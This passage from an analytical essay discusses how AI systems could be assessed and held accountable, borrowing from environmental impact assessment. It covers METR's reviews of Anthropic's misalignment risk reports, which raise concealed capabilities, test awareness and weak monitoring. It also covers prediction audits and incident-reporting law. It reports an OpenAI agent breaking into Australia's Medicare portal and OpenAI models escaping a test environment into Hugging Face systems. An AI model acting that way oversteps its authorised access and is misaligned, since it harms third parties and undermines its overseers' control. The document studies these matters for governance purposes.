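| Company's control over the text | It writes the report but not the assurer's conclusion | It can remove confidential information | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

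In every column, the company chooses who checks it. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

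Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Because Anthropic has no veto, METR can now embarrass the company in public, which answers part of the criticism. But METR still can't stop a release, or stay if Anthropic asks it to leave. The social ties that drew criticism are also hard to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. Irene Solaiman, whose list of social effects Reuel and colleagues used and who now leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

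### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what such checks can achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case as a series of claims. One claim about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal. The company also lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models notice more often than it thinks when they are being tested. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

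METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

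The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself, because limited abilities protect people only until Anthropic builds a more capable model. If its safeguards had been the main protection, the finding might have stayed valid for longer. An ordinary assurer might have confirmed the rating without examining the reason for it.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR received its employee-like access, so they could point out a weak argument but not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. It suggested changes, which METR says did not alter its conclusions.

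Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had seen far more for this assessment than for the October review, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. The November assessment's conclusion was better informed, but readers had to take much more of it on trust than in the October review, where they could see the whole argument.

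In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous risk report, so anyone checking a company against its own rules also needs a record of how those rules have changed.

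Some reviews lead to corrections. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verification is the wrong priority for now, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge the evaluators' work. One objection is that companies will give evaluators less access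 if they publish more. To address this, a second, unconnected evaluator could see the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

Readers can also learn more from specific facts than from a rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure in the August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Most press coverage led instead with the rating's change from "very low" to "low". Knowing about the gap lets readers ask why nobody had noticed it sooner, while a one-word rating gives them little to follow up on.

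Anthropic's risk reports deal with catastrophes, so METR's reviews of them would not cover something like the 4,000 lost call-centre jobs. No one could check that number from a single set of records, because the developer knows how many calls the agent takes at each client, while each client knows its own payroll. The licence could require all 40 clients to give their staffing figures to one assurer, who would match them with the developer's call records. The assurer could publish the combined result without naming any client, and say whether the developer had asked for anything to be left out.

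## Checking afterwards whether predictions and promises held

An assurer can confirm that a client firm counted its redundancies correctly without asking whether anyone had predicted them, or whether the client kept the promises it made before it bought the agent. Follow-up deals with those questions, and it begins once a project has gone ahead. Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, describe four activities:

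1. Monitoring: someone measures conditions before the project starts and again while it runs.
2. Evaluation: an assessor compares the results with the predictions and with any standards the project has to meet.
3. Management: the company corrects whatever has gone wrong.
4. Communication: the company tells the people affected, and future assessors learn from the results.

They add a fifth element, governance, which settles who does this work and who pays for it. In the call-centre case, a client might record callers' waiting times before installing the agent and again six months later. If callers with some accents wait longer than the developer predicted, the client can send more of them straight to a person, and the developer can correct its forecast for the next client.

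Follow-up should last as long as the project does, but companies and regulators often neglect it, and academics have done much of the comparing of predictions with results. Researchers who examined eight Finnish road projects found that the official follow-up reports usually did not compare the results with the original predictions. All eight projects monitored the natural environment, but more than half paid little attention to social and economic effects. Two had plans for further monitoring that were not carried out for lack of money. The same habits would be worse for AI, where people argue most about the social effects.

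### How accurate past predictions were

The first national audit of impact predictions appeared in Australia in 1991. It covered only important numerical predictions that could be checked against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. On this kind of scale, a prediction of 100 tonnes of pollution is 50 percent accurate if the true figure is either 50 or 200. Predictions were less accurate on average where the effect was worse than expected (33 percent) than where it was no worse (53 percent). For an effect worse than expected, an accuracy of 33 percent would mean it was about three times as large as predicted.

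The British results in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) look much better. Using site visits, interviews and documents, the researchers examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check only 488, and judged 383 of those (79 percent) "accurate" or "nearly accurate". They found just six effects that nobody had predicted.

The Australian percentage measures how close predicted numbers were to actual ones, on average, while the British one is the share of predictions judged accurate enough. Suppose five firms each predict 100 redundancies, and four of them make 60 people redundant and the fifth makes 20. The average accuracy is 52 percent. An auditor who accepts anything above half the predicted number as "nearly accurate" would pass four of the five, or 80 percent.

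The British percentage also leaves out the 377 predictions that nobody could check, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing was wrong. If they are included, the share confirmed falls to 44 percent, which matches the Australian figure only by coincidence.

In a 1987 American audit of 239 predicted effects from 29 environmental impact statements, relatively few predictions were wrong. But only 30 percent were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, observes that assessors still tend not to say how uncertain their predictions are, perhaps because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

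Companies may be especially optimistic about benefits. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, compared forecasts for three coal mines in British Columbia with public records. The mines delivered 59 percent of the predicted employment and 34 percent of the predicted corporate tax revenue. Regulators had approved the mines, which are in the habitat of endangered caribou, because they judged that such benefits outweighed the damage. Three mines are a small sample, and a fall in the price of coal can make an honest forecast wrong. But a developer that promises new jobs supervising its AI agents has the same reason to exaggerate as a mining company.

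None of these audits covered software, and it is probably harder to forecast how 40 employers will use a product than how much dust a quarry will produce. If a forecast of 4,000 lost jobs were 44 percent accurate, the true number would be about 1,800 or about 9,100. The earlier range of 3,500 to 5,500 for the call-centre case is much narrower because it applies to job losses measured after they happened.

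### Whether companies keep their promises

Authorities usually attach conditions to an approval, such as a limit on noise or a duty to replant a hillside. Youthed (2009), in *Assessing and managing the potential for compliance default of applications*, checked projects in part of South Africa's Eastern Cape and found that they broke an average of 49 percent of their conditions, with individual projects ranging from none to all. Municipalities building basic infrastructure, such as sewage works and low-income housing, had the worst record, and private companies in competitive markets had the best. Youthed made the checks with colleagues from the provincial environment department, so the results don't rely on builders' own reports, but they come from a single region.

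A broken condition did not always cause serious damage. Overall impact was low at 58 percent of the projects and high at only 1 percent. At 39 percent of the projects, many conditions were broken but the impact was low. Some conditions presumably mattered little, so an inspector with limited time should concentrate on the ones that prevent serious harm. Inspection seems to have helped, since the average rate of broken conditions fell as the follow-up continued.

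The timing of an inspection also matters. One South African landfill site had an incinerator installed in 2003, but a year later it was not working and staff were burning waste elsewhere on the site. An inspector who came only in the first week might have recorded the incinerator requirement as met. Similarly, a call-centre client could promise that callers can always reach a person, hire enough staff for the launch, and then let the team shrink while the option stays on the menu. To check for this, an assessor could have test callers ring every few months, ask for a person and time the wait.

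### Whether certified management systems help

A company can also do much of its own follow-up through an environmental management system, and an outside auditor can certify that the system meets ISO 14001. The standard doesn't set a required level of environmental performance, so researchers have had to test whether certification reduces pollution.

Certified factories may pollute less because cleaner companies are more likely to apply. Suppose certified factories emit 80 tonnes a year on average and other factories emit 100. If the certified ones already emitted 85 tonnes before they applied, and the others' emissions have not changed, certification can account for at most 5 tonnes of the 20-tonne difference.

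Michael Toffel, then at Harvard Business School, tested for this in 2006 with data on thousands of American manufacturing sites. He found that the standard did attract sites with better environmental records, but that these sites then improved more than similar sites without a certificate. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reached a similar result in 2005 for more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act, after allowing for each facility's history. However, the economist Philippe Barla's 2007 study of paper mills in Quebec found that one kind of water pollution fell modestly after certification, while two other measures did not improve.

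As in the call-centre comparison, a change of management in the same year could explain part of the gain. The evidence still favours a modest improvement on average, but a customer can't infer much about a particular site from its certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the same kind of certifiable standard for managing AI. If the agent's developer held a certificate, clients would know that it had a routine for reviewing its product's effects, but they would still need to ask what the reviews had found.

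### Writing a prediction that someone can check

A developer could easily write a prediction about jobs that nobody can test:

> Some clients may adjust their staffing over time, but the agent should have only a limited effect on employment overall.

A "limited" effect could mean 400 jobs or 10,000. The sentence has no date, and no indication of what would have happened without the agent. A better version would be:

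> In the 12 months after launch, the agent will cause the 40 client firms to cut about 4,000 more call-centre jobs than they would have without it, from a starting total of 50,000. There is an 80 percent chance that the number will be between 2,000 and 8,000. An independent assurer will compare the client firms with 30 similar firms, listed in the appendix, that do not use the agent. It will calculate the result from payroll records and publish it two months after the year ends.

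Suppose the clients then cut 7,000 jobs, while the comparison firms cut 7 percent of theirs. At that rate the clients would have cut 3,500 jobs without the agent, so the assurer attributes the other 3,500 to the agent, and the prediction holds. Someone who saw only the total of 7,000 would think the developer had been far too optimistic. Because the developer listed the comparison firms in advance, it can't pick a more flattering set after seeing the results.

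A developer that fears criticism could forecast a very wide range, such as between 0 and 50,000 lost jobs, which is almost certain to include the actual number. Detecting this habit takes a series of forecasts. If a developer makes 50 forecasts and gives each range an 80 percent chance of containing the result, about 40 of the results should fall inside. If only 25 do, its ranges are too narrow, and if all 50 do, they are probably too wide.

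A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a developer predicts that its AI agent will lead clients to cut 4,000 extra jobs, and a union uses that figure to win a slower introduction, after which the clients cut only 1,500, the forecast was wrong but useful. The developer should therefore state which protective measures its forecast assumes, so that an auditor can tell whether the forecast was bad or people's response to it reduced the job losses.

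Predictions about unlikely catastrophes are much harder to check. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of five years without an accident is 99.5 percent if that estimate is right, and still 95 percent if the true risk is ten times as high, so five years without an accident would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate. But the developer can make testable predictions about its safeguards, such as that its misuse filter will run on every conversation and that it will block at least 99 of 100 dangerous requests written by outside experts. The first of these predictions would have been wrong for Anthropic during the eleven months when its filters did not run on contractors' conversations.

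### When to assess again

Some events should reopen an assessment before the next planned check. The developer and its clients could agree on a list in the licence.

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer replaces the model behind the agent | Repeat the accent and privacy tests before any client switches |
| New use | An insurer lets the agent reject claims | Assess it as a new product |
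| Threshold crossed | Callers who ask for a person wait more than ten minutes on average | The client gives the agent fewer calls until the wait falls |
| Failed prediction | The agent costs more than 8,000 jobs | Find the mistaken assumption and correct other forecasts that used it |
| Outside event | Another company's agent, built on the same model, leaks data | Look for the same fault |
| Passage of time | A year has gone by | Carry out a short review |

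The developer will know about a new model before the insurer does, but the insurer may be the only one who knows that it has started using the agent to reject claims. The licence should therefore require each to tell the other about such changes.

Developers update their software too often to do a new assessment each time. Instead, the developer could run the same set of test calls after each update and reassess only if the results worsen by more than, say, 5 percent. It should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, not just the previous one. Otherwise, ten updates that each made the agent 1 percent worse at understanding an accent would leave it nearly 10 percent worse without triggering a reassessment.

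### Reporting incidents

Scheduled checks are too slow to catch a sudden failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
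|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials hear of the breach | 92 |

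OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server run its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

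The longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it discovered by looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the next 29 days, but it would not have shortened those 54 unless it also led OpenAI to watch its agents more closely as they worked. The government was slow as well, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

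Several American states now set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after which developers of frontier models will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. If a 72-hour limit had applied in Australia, starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email.

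However, a law like New York's might not have applied to the Medicare breach. Under that law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that reads non-public files and injures nobody would probably fall outside both definitions. A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it excludes near misses that could help them prevent something worse.

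LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are also weak because they require incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in old records. A company that deleted its records after a month would have had nothing to search by August. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, and those also depend on the developer having kept its records.

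In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because nobody yet knows which rules for frontier AI will work. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide early how officials will sort the reports. Both matter for gathering evidence, since a regulator would learn very little from a report that an agent "accessed an external system" without further detail.

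European law is also unclear about which AI incidents companies must report. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered that incident but might not cover future ones.

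Australia has promised to require AI incident reporting but has not yet done so. In November 2026 the government announced plans for an AI regulator and for rules that would make frontier developers assess risks and report incidents (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. According to *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026), the recommendations ask officials to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but do not set a rule or a starting date. The government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

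New York has exempted developers' incident reports from its public records law. Companies may report more frankly if they know that competitors and journalists won't read the reports, but then other developers can't learn from the mistakes. American aviation has used a compromise since 1976. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the reports. This would work less well for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

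Incident reporting would work better among the 40 client firms. The licence could require each client to report any leak or dangerous answer to the developer within three days, including near misses such as wrong advice about a medicine dose that a supervisor corrected in time. The developer would then warn the other 39 without naming the client. Job losses build up over months, and no single day's redundancies would look like an incident, so the scheduled checks would have to track them instead.

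## Who can demand changes

Suppose a check one year after launch finds that the customer-service agent has eliminated 9,000 jobs, when its developer predicted 4,000. The finding helps only if someone can make the developer or its clients respond. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. When a company needs a US federal permit for a pipeline, the company is the actor and the agency that issues the permit is the forum.

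In a voluntary human rights assessment, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, the company is both the actor being assessed and the forum that judges it. It commissions the study, then decides which findings to act on and whether anyone else may read them. Companies usually keep these assessments private, so customers can't react to them. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of voluntary assessments, that the public is a forum too because customers can boycott a company that behaves badly. Facebook did publish its assessment on Myanmar, and under public pressure it removed accounts belonging to the head of the army, but nobody outside the company had the authority to order anything more.

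Companies that judge their own compliance can also change what a rule means. Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh, who study how organisations respond to law, call this "legal endogeneity". Legislators leave a term such as "adequate assessment" vague, companies settle on their own way of complying, and after some years people accept that practice as the meaning of the law. An assessment may then become a formality that shows only that it was done.

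A separate regulator can drift the same way if it deals mainly with the industry. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, therefore argue that accountability requires the public to have a way to challenge the regulator as well as the company. In environmental law, people do this mostly by going to court.

### What American courts enforce

Opponents of a project can ask a federal court to decide whether an agency properly studied the project's effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires, but not whether the project is a good idea.

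The Supreme Court made this plain in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the case about a ski resort and mule deer. The resort's opponents argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for protecting the deer before it could issue a permit. The court disagreed, holding that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could approve a resort that would harm the deer as long as it had studied and disclosed the harm. The developers never built the resort, but that was because of local opposition and disputes over water.

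In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also narrowed what an agency has to study. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had said too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. It held that agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects, and that a flaw in a statement is not always a reason to cancel an approval. If an agency licensed the customer-service agent under a law like NEPA, it could use the same reasoning to treat redundancies at the 40 client firms as separate decisions by other companies.

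Enforcing procedure can still force an agency to change its rules and can delay projects. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for licensing nuclear plants, including one at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, made a "mockery" of NEPA. Licensing slowed sharply for more than a year while the commission rewrote the rules, though the Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975. Opponents now have less power to cause such a delay, because the law of December 2026 lets a project go ahead while the agency corrects its review.

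People harmed by software may also struggle to sue. American federal courts generally require a person to show a concrete injury of their own, and Metcalf and colleagues found that courts often do not recognise the harms that algorithms cause. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a thief. He could sue because he had spent a night in jail. He did so in 2021, and in a settlement three years later, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match. A caller who loses two minutes because an AI agent can't understand her accent would struggle to show an injury a court would accept, even if the same thing happened to a million others.

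### Lenders that can withhold money

A lender can demand changes without a new law by making them conditions of a loan. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, requires its clients to meet performance standards, which include assessing social and environmental effects, consulting affected communities and setting up a complaints process. If a client breaks the conditions, the IFC can withhold the next instalment.

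People who think an IFC project has harmed them can also go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, an office independent of the IFC's lending staff. It can mediate between the sides or investigate whether the IFC followed its own standards, but it can't order a remedy. In 2007 community groups in Indonesia complained about the palm oil company Wilmar. The ombudsman concluded in 2009 that the IFC had let commercial pressures override its standards, and the World Bank Group then suspended new palm oil investments worldwide until 2011. Some villages also recovered land or received compensation through mediation.

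Fishing communities in the Indian state of Gujarat did less well. In 2013 the ombudsman criticised the IFC over its loan to a coal-fired power station there. The decision on how to respond was left to the IFC, which was again judging its own conduct, and it rejected much of the criticism. The communities sued in the United States and in 2019 won a Supreme Court ruling that the IFC does not have absolute immunity from lawsuits. Lower courts later dismissed the case because the events at its centre had happened in India.

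Lenders could set similar conditions for a data centre, where a developer may borrow heavily and draw the money in stages. They have less power over a company that raises money by selling shares. Anthropic made its stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and shareholders who have already paid cannot withhold an instalment. In the call-centre case, the client firms are best placed to do what the IFC does, because they pay the developer every month. They could withhold part of the fee until the developer fixed the agent's trouble with accents, but they have no reason to do so over job losses, which save them money.

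### Vigilance and due diligence laws

France lets outsiders go to court over a company's due diligence. Its 2017 vigilance law applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment by its operations, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers. If a company fails to do so within three months of a formal warning, a union, charity or other party with an interest can ask a judge to order it to comply. Victims can also claim compensation for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

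In December 2023 a Paris court ruled in a case the union SUD PTT had brought against La Poste, the postal company, after undocumented workers were found working for its subcontractors. The court ordered La Poste to identify and rank its risks more precisely, check its subcontractors against those risks, consult unions about a procedure for raising concerns, and monitor whether its measures worked. It refused to impose the specific protections the union wanted, because the law leaves those to the company. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025. La Poste therefore had to write a better plan. An American court can require something similar of a federal agency, but in France a union could demand it directly from the company.

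The 2024 version of the EU due diligence directive would have gone further by requiring every member state to let victims claim compensation from a company that intentionally or negligently broke its duties. The 2026 reform removed that requirement, so each country now decides for itself. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*, the reform also reduced the pressure on companies by limiting fines to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and no longer requiring companies to end a relationship with a harmful supplier as a last resort. There are no decided cases, because companies do not have to comply until July 2029.

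Under the reform, companies also start by looking for harm in information "already reasonably available" to them, which spares suppliers many questionnaires. But a developer that has never asked its clients about redundancies has no such information, and it may prefer not to have any, since courts can hold a company liable for ignoring a danger it knew about. The directive may also cover few of the 40 clients, because it applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees in total, and the clients average 1,250 call-centre workers each.

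### AI assessment duties as they stand

The table lists the main laws that require someone to assess AI. The laws in Canada and California are in force, as are the EU's duties for the most capable models.

| Law | Who assesses | Who sees the result | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: fundamental rights assessment, from 2 December 2027 | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | A national authority; the public sees a summary if the user is a public body | The national authority |
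| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
| Canada's federal directive | The department using the system | The public | Senior officials, or ministers for systems with the highest impact |
| Colorado's 2024 law, replaced before it took effect | Mainly the organisation using the system | The attorney general, on request | A court, if the attorney general sued |
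| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public in summary, and a state office | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The public in summary, and a state office | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |

The EU's fundamental rights assessment is the closest of these to an environmental impact statement. Before first using a high-risk system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, who might be harmed and how, and what it will do if harm occurs. It must send the result to the national authority but needn't wait for approval. The authority can later order changes or take a dangerous system off the market.

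Organisations were due to start these assessments in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, a few days before the deadline. The new date for the listed high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

Only a few of the 40 clients would have to do an assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software for recruiting or managing workers as examples of high-risk uses. A bank would need an assessment if its agent decides who gets a loan, but not if the agent only answers questions about opening hours. Employers also have to tell workers before a high-risk system starts to manage them, but that duty would not cover workers whom an agent replaces.

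The EU has much stronger powers over the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train belongs in this group. Developers of these models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also expanded the office's enforcement role. In theory, systemic risks can include serious effects on society as a whole, but the code of practice that most developers follow concentrates on dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The office is therefore unlikely to order a developer to withdraw a model because it put people out of work.

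Canada's directive gives the public the most to read, because departments must publish their completed questionnaires. A system rated Level III needs approval from the department's most senior official, and one rated Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government is therefore the forum for its own projects. Metcalf and colleagues cite Canadian critics who consider a scored questionnaire a shallow form of accountability, because a department can complete it without explaining how the system works.

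Colorado and New York have backed away from stronger rules. Colorado's 2024 law would have required annual impact assessments from organisations that use AI for important decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that relies on notices and explanations instead. New York's legislature voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The resulting law, like California's SB 53, requires developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines for breaking them.

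California's privacy regulator also requires businesses to assess the risks of using automated systems for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending. The regulator can demand the full assessment, but the public has no right to see it.

### Whether organisations comply

New York City was one of the first places to require private employers to have their AI assessed. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law on software that substantially helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and sex every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

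In early 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society reported that 155 students had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. They called this "null compliance" because they could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software helps "substantially", so one that has published nothing may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply to it.

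The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that enforcement was weak. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with questions about hiring software, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls.

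The department relied on complaints, which are poorly suited to hiring software because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software ranked them, let alone whether the employer had it audited. A regulator of AI would have to look for violations itself, as the comptroller's auditors did.

Canada's record is hard to judge for a similar reason. In 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden published a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government. Departments had published only 18 assessments by then. Many of the tools do not support decisions about individuals, so their departments may have had no duty to assess them, and an outsider can't easily tell which tools required an assessment.

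In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group could take its complaint no further than that office.

Outsiders sometimes get results without legal power. In 2018 the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini showed that facial analysis software from large companies made the most mistakes on the faces of darker-skinned women. Metcalf and colleagues describe a follow-up a year later, which found that the systems she had tested were significantly less biased than those from companies she had not tested. This suggests that embarrassing companies can get them to fix a fault, at least one that anyone can demonstrate with a set of photographs. An outsider would find it much harder to show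 that an AI agent had eliminated 4,000 jobs.

### The proposal to block training

None of the American laws above lets anyone stop a dangerous model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should have the power to prevent or discourage the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. In a November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress create a power to stop dangerous models, including those that a company trains or uses only internally.

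Under the proposal, a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check whether the company's safeguards worked as described. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, its internal use or its training. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

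A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait.

A regulator that could only block releases would miss dangers from AI systems that companies use internally. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was in use only inside OpenAI, so there was no release to block.

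Stopping a model before it exists is harder to justify. An inspector can measure a train's brakes, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. Lifland expects contested judgement calls because these risks are still poorly understood, but supports the power to stop training because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own gains. This seems right for the worst dangers, if the agency must give reasons and the company can appeal. It would also help if the agency assessed what already exists before training starts, such as the company's security and the record of its previous model.

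Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that pass a threshold without matching safeguards. He likes the waiting period, which requires less judgement, but thinks it is too short. His group's modelling suggests that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

OpenAI proposed a much weaker forum in a plan published in June, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A federal centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed a deadline. The centre could therefore only advise, and only if it had enough staff to finish on time. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the centre had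 worked out how to test models, SB 53 would be gone with no working replacement yet. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

Anthropic's drafting has not always matched its essays. In October 2026 Politico obtained the company's confidential draft of a bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise it. Officials might never be able to block a model if they had to show in advance that it threatened 51 people rather than 49.

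None of this is law. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the companies as building a national structure for governing themselves. If the proposals lead to nothing more, AI companies will be in the position Facebook was in with its human rights assessment.

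### The charge of regulatory capture

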